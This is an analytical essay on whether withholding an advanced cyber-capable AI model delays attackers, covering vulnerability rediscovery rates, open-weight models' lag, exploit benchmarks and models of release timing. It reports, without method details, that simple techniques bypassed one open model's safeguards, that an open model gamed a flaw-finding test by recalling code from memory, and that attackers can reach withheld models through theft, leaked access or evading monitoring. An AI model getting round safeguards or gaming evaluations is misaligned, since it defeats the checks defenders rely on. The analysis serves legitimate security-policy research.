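In a more recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so owners of affected systems have to switch to different algorithms rather than patch their code. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

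In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a discovery affecting algorithms now in use was new and valid. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

The companies didn't say that they had found the same weaknesses, so this doesn't prove that capable AI systems converge on the same flaws. If they did find the same ones, a third developer with a similar model would probably find them too, and secrecy would cause little delay. If they found different ones, the mathematics may contain more weaknesses than expected. Any one of them might then stay secret longer, but rivals would have others to find. Without the dates, outsiders also can't tell whether the discoveries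 came days or months apart.

The companies expect others to catch up. They note that American labs aren't the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are still withholding the details, which makes sense if they want time to replace the affected algorithms. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. A secret that lasts a year would therefore protect the two companies' systems but not everyone else's.

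In July, by contrast, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing they could exploit immediately.

### What overlap does to the case for withholding

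As overlap rises, withholding a model gives less protection, and it becomes more useful to fix the flaws the model finds before attackers find them. Suppose a withheld model finds 1,000 flaws and defenders fix them all immediately. The table shows how many of those flaws attackers would have found within a year without the model, and how many they would not. The 80% row is a guess at what might happen once attackers have a similar model.

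| Overlap in a year | Flaws that fixing takes from attackers | Flaws that attackers would not have found |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (close to RAND's figure) | 60 | 940 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 127 | 873 |
| 20% (close to the Android rate) | 200 | 800 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 800 | 200 |

As overlap rises from 6% to 20%, the benefit from fixing more than triples, but the number of flaws that secrecy keeps from attackers falls by only about 15%. At the 2017 rates, the critics' second premise is false for at least four-fifths of the flaws. It is a strong argument against secrecy only if overlap is far higher than either study measured.

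Attackers ignore most of the flaws they already know about, and a public model would also have helped more defenders find and fix flaws, so the 940 or 800 in the last column aren't a forecast of attacks. But even the smallest number in the middle column, 60, could matter. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, so denying them 60 potential zero-days would be worthwhile if they would have used even a quarter of those.

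Those benefits also depend on fixing flaws quickly. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Android, other people had rediscovered 13.9% of flaws within a month and 21.9% within a year, so a fix that took a month would come too late to pre-empt nearly two-thirds of the year's rediscoveries. The real share of early rediscoveries may be smaller, because later ones often happen after the fix and are never recorded.

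Overlap also grows as attackers' tools improve, so the case for giving defenders a head start is stronger than any single row of the table shows. Attackers might find only 60 to 200 of the 1,000 flaws in a year without a comparable model, but 800 once they have one. If defenders have installed all the fixes by then, attackers can't exploit those 800 flaws, and secrecy will have kept them from finding most of them in the meantime.

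In their version of this calculation, critics assume that attackers already have good enough tools. If public models could already find 800 of the 1,000 flaws in April 2026, and attackers could exploit them, secrecy protected only the other 200. In that case, the 800 needed fixing urgently, and keeping Mythos Preview from thousands of independent researchers left fewer people to help. The Linux duplicates suggest that the critics are right about the easier flaws. They don't show that the critics are right about flaws that took Mythos Preview to find, or about exploits that only it could write.

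## How soon can attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere?

Attackers can't get an exploit that only Mythos Preview can write until they have a comparable model. The critics' third premise is that they will have one soon. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that came close to it on tests of exploit writing. Whether that model was equivalent depends on the test and on who is using the model.

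A draft scale from Anthropic offers a reasonable standard of equivalence. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company proposed it for rating ways around a model's blocks. A bypass scores zero if a public tool gets an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with no extra expert help and an equivalent harness (the software that gives a model tasks, runs its code and returns the results). By this standard, a model that matches Mythos Preview only after a specialist has built tools for it can replace Mythos Preview for that specialist, but not for a beginner.

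### The models that followed

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Selected defenders |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows similar skill in UK tests | The public, with limits on risky cyber requests |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners |
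| End of August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone, by download |
| October | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users of Moonshot's own version |
| November | Moonshot publishes its weights | Anyone, by download |

A second US developer, OpenAI, reached a similar level within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos Preview in so little time, so the two companies probably developed the capability independently.

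OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public but restricted high-risk cyber uses and reserved a version with looser limits for vetted security professionals. Withholding Mythos Preview may have delayed attackers by only weeks if they could get past those restrictions. Other attackers had to wait for an open-weight model.

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), gave attackers a capable assistant they could run privately, but probably not the skill that Anthropic was withholding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Opus 4.6 had produced a working Firefox exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

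Z.ai closed much of the remaining gap in two months. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026), so the improvement came from further training. A shortage of computing power is therefore a weaker barrier than some people expected. In June, Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued that China lacked the chips and data for a competitive frontier model (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). He may be right about building the best model overall, but catching up in one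 skill probably takes far fewer chips and far less data.

### How testers measure the lag

Testers usually estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer, by comparing release dates. They give an open-weight model the same tasks as older closed models, find the closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

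AISI's July estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, rests on two kinds of task. One is a set of 70 short exercises, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to those for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on these, a lag of four months. The other is the same 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and tended to stall around the eleventh step.

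AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from these comparisons and similar ones for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI has fewer simulated networks than exercises, so it treats the networks as weaker evidence. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

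Other groups have measured the lag for later models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from Epoch AI that combines many cybersecurity benchmarks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives its estimate. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, as do the calculations of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

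| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, in AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

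The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are only two to three months apart, but they lead to different conclusions about whether it had caught up with Mythos Preview. A four-month lag goes back to when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were new, while a lag of six to seven months goes back to January or February, before either existed.

A lag measured this way also poorly predicts how long a particular advance will take to spread. AISI warned in July that its figures did not show whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend for cyber skills. If open-weight models had kept trailing that trend by 4 to 7 months, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected many companies to have models of this class 6 to 12 months after 2 June.

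Anthropic announced much sooner, in September 2026, that similarly capable models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). It was referring to GLM-5.3 in particular, so its forecast that many companies would have such models had not yet come true, but attackers need only one such model.

### Writing exploits

Exploit writing is the most relevant skill to compare, because it was a main reason for the limited release. One common test is ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks built on known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model submits code, and a grading tool runs it and measures how much control the code gains over V8. The model earns full marks if its code can make V8 run any instructions the attacker chooses.

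The table shows Mosk's figures, which draw on results from CAISI and OpenAI, alongside those from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Japanese figures come from *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a news report on the institute's October evaluation.

| Model | US figures | Japanese figures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | not listed |
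| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | not listed | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% | 52.1% |

The US figure for GLM-5.3 also comes from the Japanese report, which gives CAISI's score as about 9.8 points out of 16. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers made one. If CAISI scored Mythos Preview the same way, GLM-5.3 did slightly better. But Opus 4.8 scored more than five points higher in the US figures than in the Japanese ones, so differences of that size between testers mean little. GLM-5.3 did score much better than GLM-5.2. In the Japanese test, it reached the highest level of control on eight tasks, up from none for GLM-5.2.

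Anthropic's own comparison gave a similar result. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, AsiaOne reports. Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past those of the guarded Claude models. This second finding calls for caution, because Anthropic sells access to guarded models in competition with cheaper ones that customers can download, and it gains if governments and buyers see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. The similar success rates in writing exploits are easier to believe, because they make Anthropic's withheld model look less special and because testers in two governments also found that GLM-5.3 was strong.

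Epoch AI's lower estimate may still be right about exploit writing in general, because GLM-5.3 could be unusually good at exploiting V8, a heavily studied program whose old flaws are publicly documented. The Japanese institute notes that the model may have seen analyses, fixes or even exploits for these flaws in training, so the scores don't show how it would do on a flaw nobody has written about.

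Memory also helped GLM-5.3 in another test, in which Irregular, an AI security firm, planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Sometimes the remembered code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Attackers can't use memory this way to find a flaw that has been in a program from the start, because there is no clean original to compare it with. However, Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory may inflate the scores of both open and closed models.

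### Carrying out whole attacks

Open-weight models took longer to catch up on complete attacks. Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated operations, modelled on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route into a network, move between machines and recover from mistakes. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

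Pogorelec adds that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That suggests a lag of about eight months for multi-stage attacks, twice CAISI's overall figure for the same model. In AISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was also further behind on the simulated network than on short exercises. A long attack requires a model to follow a plan over many steps, and AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of the plan.

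Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than the earlier ones. Neither model finished AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, five to six months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June.

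AISI did not compare Kimi with Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 is the later model and probably at least as capable. If so, attackers could download a model roughly as good as Mythos Preview at carrying out whole attacks seven to eight months after its launch. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model by then, so attackers had caught up with the spring's models, but the leading developers already had more capable ones. AISI concludes that the overall gap has broadly held since July.

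### Small models and the tools around them

Some critics argued that attackers didn't have to wait. AISLE's April test had shown that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic described, but AISLE had given the models the relevant code. That makes the task easier, because a model searching a whole program can also flag code that has no flaw. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, a model that recognises the bad function 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will produce about 500 false alarms that somebody has to check. A model that can test its own findings, as Mythos Preview did, saves that work.

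Attackers can also build tools to do the checking. Riegler and colleagues tested how much such tools contribute, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a target program. They then combined the model with a search for suspicious code patterns, a hand-made collection of exploits, and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The full system found all nine vulnerabilities.

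The researchers then removed the hand-made parts and tested the model on its own. It never produced an input that crashed the program at any of the nine flaws, but it named the correct line of code for two of them. Most of the skill came from the hand-made parts, so the study is poor evidence that a tiny model can replace Mythos Preview. The researchers had also planted the flaws themselves, which makes it easier to build tools that catch them.

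They also describe a larger experiment, which is better evidence for the critics. Another team's system, AgentFlow, automatically redesigns the harness around a model and keeps the changes that work. With a much larger open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and the vendor confirmed all of them. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious code. The search used 192 specialised processors for a week, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

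So a well-funded team could already find valuable flaws without Mythos Preview, if it had people able to build the system. Axios reports that AISLE said in June its own tools were outperforming Mythos in several tests. AISLE sells security products, so it has as much reason to play down Mythos as Anthropic has to talk it up. Neither case meets the standard of "no extra expert help". But a harness is software, so once somebody publishes or sells a good one, less skilled attackers can use it too.

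Riegler and colleagues call restricting models necessary but not sufficient, because a regulator who controls only the model doesn't restrict the part of the capability that comes from the tools.

### Getting at the withheld model

An attacker could also try to steal the withheld model's weights. Success would immediately end the head start over that attacker, and the developer would permanently lose control of that copy. Probably only a state or an unusually capable criminal group could do this. Outsiders might not learn of the theft for a long time, since the thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

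Other attackers might buy or borrow access from someone who has it. Each organisation Anthropic adds to its programme brings more employees and accounts that could leak access, and by June the programme had about 200 organisations. OpenAI's restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, created more places where a leak could happen. The developer can close an account once it notices the abuse, so this access may not last.

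A rival developer can instead use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that models built this way without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

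Restricting a model's release denies attackers the original and may also lengthen the diffusion lag, because rivals can't easily distill a model (train on its outputs) if they can't use it. Nobody has measured this effect. It didn't stop GLM-5.3 from coming close to Mythos Preview within five months, even though Anthropic's terms barred Chinese companies from using Mythos Preview.

Finally, an attacker can misuse a public model, as spies did with Claude in a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The attacker has to avoid or outlast the developer's monitoring, which is slow and unreliable for a beginner. Open-weight models removed that obstacle, so after August even an attacker who could steal or borrow a withheld model had less reason to do so.

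### From equal scores to effective use

Attackers who get a model that matches Mythos Preview on a benchmark still have to get it working before they can be as effective as someone with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored only 3.8% on ExploitBench in the Japanese institute's first run, less than its predecessor. The testers found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its code to the grading tool. They changed how the harness passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52.1%. A criminal who runs the same model with poor settings might conclude that it's useless until somebody shares better settings.

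Cost is a smaller obstacle. A 700-billion-parameter model won't run on a home computer, but attackers can rent servers. 日本時事新聞 also mentions a report of attackers running an open-weight model on a cloud system they had hijacked. The Japanese institute estimated that GLM-5.3's attempts cost about $17 per task at commercial prices. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it was compared with.

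Real targets are also harder than test ones. The Japanese institute ran V8 alone, without the sandbox and other protections of a complete browser, and AISI's July simulations had no active defenders. But GLM-5.3's skill carries over to at least some real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working Firefox exploits from published fixes.

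Attackers may not need an equally capable model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could gain a lot from a weaker model they run privately, because it can help with many tasks. One person could manage a team of AI agents that break into networks, stay hidden and spread to other machines. This argument weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview in one respect, because much of the danger may come from models Anthropic doesn't control. But it also implies that a skilled group may get most of what it wants from an open model, while a beginner still depends on the strongest model to make up for missing skill.

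The delay from withholding therefore varied widely between attackers. For a group that could get round GPT-5.5's restrictions or build something like AgentFlow, it may have been a few weeks or nothing. Attackers who relied on downloadable models had to wait until the end of August for comparable exploit writing, and probably until November for comparable skill at whole attacks. They then needed more time to learn to use the models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the risks began to materialise in October, but that date doesn't show how long the learning took.

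## How can the value of a delay be calculated?

Withholding Mythos Preview probably delayed some attackers by weeks and others by months. The value of the delay depends on who would otherwise have used the capability and how much protection defenders can install in the meantime. Commey puts both factors into a set of equations. Nobody has measured most of their inputs, so the results below are illustrations, but they show which facts would settle the dispute.

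### A rate for each attacker

Commey assumes that an attacker who can't use the withheld model gets a substitute after a random wait. The average wait is 1/λ years, where λ (lambda) is a yearly rate, so a rate of 2.4 means an average wait of five months. The chance of getting a substitute is the same every day, however long the attacker has already waited. At λ = 2.4 it is about 0.66% a day, so the chance of still waiting after a year is 0.9934 to the power 365, or about 9%. In general, the chance of still waiting after t years is exp(−λt), which means about 2.718 to the power −λt.

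If an attacker has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates at which they succeed add up. Suppose a criminal group could steal the model, buy access from someone who has it, or wait for another developer to release an equivalent. If the average waits are 5 years, 20 months and 7.5 months, the rates are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6 per year, for a total of 2.4. The group's average wait is then five months, shorter than for any single route, because only one has to work. Perfect security against theft would lengthen that wait by only about two weeks.

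### What release adds for each attacker

Let q stand for how much more an attacker can do with the capability than without it. If the developer releases the model, the attacker gains q immediately. If the developer withholds it, the attacker has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − exp(−λt). Release therefore adds an expected q × exp(−λt) to what the attacker can do at time t.

The table shows this for three attackers with invented waits, as a share of q.

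| Attacker | Average wait without release | Added after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service | 2 months | 61% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Criminal group | 5 months | 82% | 30% | 9% |
| Novice with almost no other route | 10 years | 99% | 95% | 90% |

After a year, release has made almost no difference to what the state can do, while nearly all of the novice's capability comes from it. But measuring only at twelve months misses the attacks that the state or the criminal group could have carried out earlier because of release. Over time, release gives each attacker extra use of the capability equal to its average wait without release, which is two months for the state and five for the criminal group.

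The same formula applies to defenders whom the developer didn't select. If the capability is equally useful to both sides, release adds more to whichever side finds substitutes more slowly. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers after a year. In another, attackers wait six months on average for a substitute and defenders wait two years. Release then adds more to defenders if the capability is equally useful to both sides, but not if it is five times as useful to attackers.

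*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers. Publication helps them less if they would get the knowledge anyway (a high λ) or can't absorb and apply it (a low q). The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the publication but not to make the discovery themselves. The zone extends to less skilled people when the published item is easy to use, like ready-made exploit code. Mythos Preview is probably that easy to use, because engineers with no security training got working exploits from it overnight.

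Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state may gain little, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power.

Shevlane and Dafoe have a more basic disagreement with the critics of withholding, about whether the decision should take into account what others will soon publish. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For the criminal group above, that means dropping the rate of 1.6 for other developers' releases and keeping the rate of 0.8 for theft and bought access. Release then adds 45% of q after a year instead of 9%.

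This is a sensible way to set a norm, because if every developer expects the others to release, they all will. But it predicts attacks poorly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights even though Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, and any estimate of what Anthropic's decision achieved has to include the effect of that release.

### The chance of a head start

Under the defender-first policy in Commey's paper, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it after a window of length τ (tau). The defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate μ (mu), so deployment takes 1/μ years on average. They get a head start only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes.

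Deployment and substitution are in a race. Their rates add, so the first of the two happens at a rate of μ + λ, and the chance that the race has ended by time τ is 1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ). Defenders win a share μ/(μ + λ) of the races. Multiplying the two gives:

chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this example, attackers take five months on average to find a substitute (λ = 2.4 per year), and the window is six months (τ = 0.5 years). If deployment takes three months on average (μ = 4), defenders win 62.5% of the races and 96% of races end within the window, so the chance that defenders win within the window is about 0.60. If deployment takes 12 months on average (μ = 1), defenders win 29% of the races and 82% end within the window, so the chance is about 0.24.

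Lengthening the window hardly helps. Even if the developer never released the model, the chances would rise only to 0.63 and 0.29. Cutting the slower defenders' average from 12 months to six would help them much more, raising their chance from 0.24 to 0.40.

A shorter window makes a delay less valuable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with cybersecurity blocks, two months after it launched Mythos Preview. If those blocks had failed immediately, the window would have lasted two months, and the chances would have been 0.41 and 0.13.

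### One release date for everyone

These results assume that each actor's wait is independent of everyone else's, which doesn't fit open-weight models. Commey acknowledges that this assumption rules out common shocks, which are events that change many actors' access at once. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker who can run the model gets it on the same day.

Suppose the only substitute is an open-weight model that appears exactly five months after the withheld one, which is close to when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Defenders have a head start if they finish deployment within five months, and the chance of that is 1 − exp(−μ × 5/12). This is 0.81 if deployment takes three months on average and 0.34 if it takes 12.

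The average wait is the same as before, but the chances are higher because a random wait averaging five months is often much shorter. In the original version, an attacker has a substitute within one month 18% of the time and within four months 55% of the time.

The evidence on open-weight models seems to fit a fixed release date better than a random wait. AISI found lags of 4 to 7 months, but at λ = 2.4 only a fifth of random waits would fall in that range. If the release were equally likely on any day from 4 to 7 months out, the chances would be 0.83 and 0.37, close to those for the fixed date. The range is only a rough guide, because neither of the models it is based on matched Mythos Preview.

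The most realistic version combines a fixed release date with the earlier rates for theft (0.2) and bought access (0.6), because both can still happen at any time. The table compares the three versions.

| Average deployment time | Random wait averaging 5 months | Open-weight release at 5 months | Release at 5 months, plus theft and bought access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
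| 5 months | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 12 months | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The middle row is closest to ordinary practice. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors. In every year since 2016, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days. If deployment times follow the pattern in the equations, a median of 105 days means an average of about five months, because a few fixes take very long. Users must then install the fix, so full deployment takes longer than that. *SoK* also found that only 5% to 26% of the flaws that finders reported in bulk to outside maintainers had been fixed. Those maintainers may match the bottom row or do worse.

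A shared date matters even more when there are many attackers. If ten groups search independently, each with an average wait of five months, the first succeeds after about 15 days on average, and defenders who take three months on average have a 14% chance of finishing before all ten. If all ten are waiting for the same release in five months, that chance is still 81%, but defenders who miss the date face all ten groups at once.

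Deployment time also isn't purely random, because defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and distribute it, and nobody does all that on the first day. In the extreme case where deployment time doesn't vary, defenders who take three months always finish before a release at five months, and those who take 12 never do. The 0.34 for slow defenders comes entirely from those who finish in less than half the average time. It makes most sense as a share of systems, with about a third protected by the deadline and two-thirds still exposed.

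### The best length for a delay

Economists studied a similar problem for single flaws long before AI could find them. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a patch. According to the summary in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write the patch but short enough to make it act. A 90-day deadline later became the industry norm.

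Arora and colleagues account for the deadline's effect on how fast the vendor works, which Commey leaves out. In the head-start formula, μ stays the same whatever the window. Suppose defenders would take six months on average without a deadline, and an open-weight substitute will appear after five. Their chance of a head start is 0.57. If the developer announced that it would release the model publicly after three months, and this halved defenders' average deployment time, the chance would rise to 0.63 despite the shorter window. A model release probably creates less pressure than the disclosure of a flaw, though, because customers learn from a disclosure which vendor has failed to act.

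*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) shows that disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for zero-days. Disclosing a flaw they would find anyway helps them little and protects users who install the fix. AI makes the search easier, which strengthens the case for disclosing individual flaws but doesn't justify releasing the AI itself.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosure usually makes sense for software flaws because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They thought misuse of AI research would often be harder to defend against, because much of it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Patches do work against a hacking model, because it attacks software. But when a flaw is disclosed, its vendor learns what to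 fix, whereas releasing a hacking model gives attackers a way to find thousands of flaws without informing vendors of any of them. This difference is a reason to give defenders some delay, but not a reason to think 90 days is the right length.

Landolt and colleagues try to calculate the right length of delay for Mythos Preview. They simulate, week by week, a race between a defender and an attacker over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch to an exploit. Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model in use.

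By their estimates, an attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, and a defender using it needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the defender usually ships the patch first. Giving both sides a better model doesn't help defenders much, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. In the simulation, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview.

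The best window for Mythos Preview came out at 24 weeks, but this figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It applies when the two sides compete over two flaws, and with one flaw the best window is 12 weeks. It also depends on success rates guessed by five copies of GPT-5.1, which the researchers told to act as different security experts, and on a penalty for delaying release that the researchers chose.

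More importantly, the simulated attacker stays a generation behind until the developer releases the new model. This excludes the critics' third premise, that attackers will soon have an equivalent model from elsewhere. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, before a 168-day window would have closed. Landolt and colleagues found that some early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on the pair of models compared, but every simulation assumed that the attacker had to wait for the developer's release. Their result about the length of the race is more convincing. How fast defenders write and test patches affected the outcome more than any of the attacker's skills did.

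### When release beats control

A head start is only one part of the decision whether to release a model. Release also lets more defenders use the model, gives other users its ordinary benefits, increases misuse by novices and, for open weights, can't be undone. Commey combines these effects into one comparison. Keeping the model under control becomes less valuable as skilled attackers find substitutes faster, because there is less delay to gain. The other effects don't depend on how fast attackers find substitutes, so there is at most one threshold rate above which release becomes the better choice.

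Suppose that giving skilled attackers the capability immediately would cause 100 units of harm over the long run, and that the other effects of release have a net benefit of 40 units. Release then causes a net harm of 60 units. If the developer keeps control, skilled attackers get the capability later, and the harm is 100 × λ/(λ + ρ), where λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. At the paper's illustrative ρ of 0.35, harm a year from now counts for about 70% as much as harm today. Control then also causes 60 units of harm when λ is 0.525, which means an average wait of about 23 months. If attackers would find a substitute sooner than that on average, release is better.

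With an average wait of five months, control leads to a loss of 87 units, so release is clearly better. But if the other effects of release were worth only 10 units, release would lead to a loss of 90 and control would be better. So even if critics are right that attackers will have an equivalent model in five months, it doesn't follow that the developer should release its model.

Sometimes no threshold exists, because the better choice is the same however fast skilled attackers catch up. If novice misuse and the inability to recall the model outweigh the benefits by 20 units, release does 120 units of net harm, more than control could do even if skilled attackers already had a substitute. If the other benefits are worth 120 units, release is better even if skilled attackers would never find a substitute.

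This calculation probably undervalues a short delay. It spreads the harm evenly over an unlimited future, so five months make little difference to the total. The harm from a hacking model is more likely to fall mostly in the first months, while the flaws it can find are still unfixed. A delay that covers those months could prevent a much larger share of the harm.

### Policy shares that are not probabilities

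Commey compares more than two policies by varying 13 inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of novice misuse and the cost of delay. The paper tests 2,048 combinations of values and counts how often each policy is best.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
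| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The 43.6% figure is a share of combinations spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose. Those combinations aren't necessarily equally likely in reality, so the figure isn't the probability that developers should publish weights with safeguards. For example, suppose release is better whenever attackers would wait less than 12 months. An analyst who tries waits from zero to 24 months will find that release is better in half the cases, while one who tries waits from zero to 48 months will find that it is better in a quarter of them, even if the two agree on all the facts.

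The Commey paper's own results change in the same way. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights were best in 33.4%. The paper states that these shares cannot be interpreted as probabilities.

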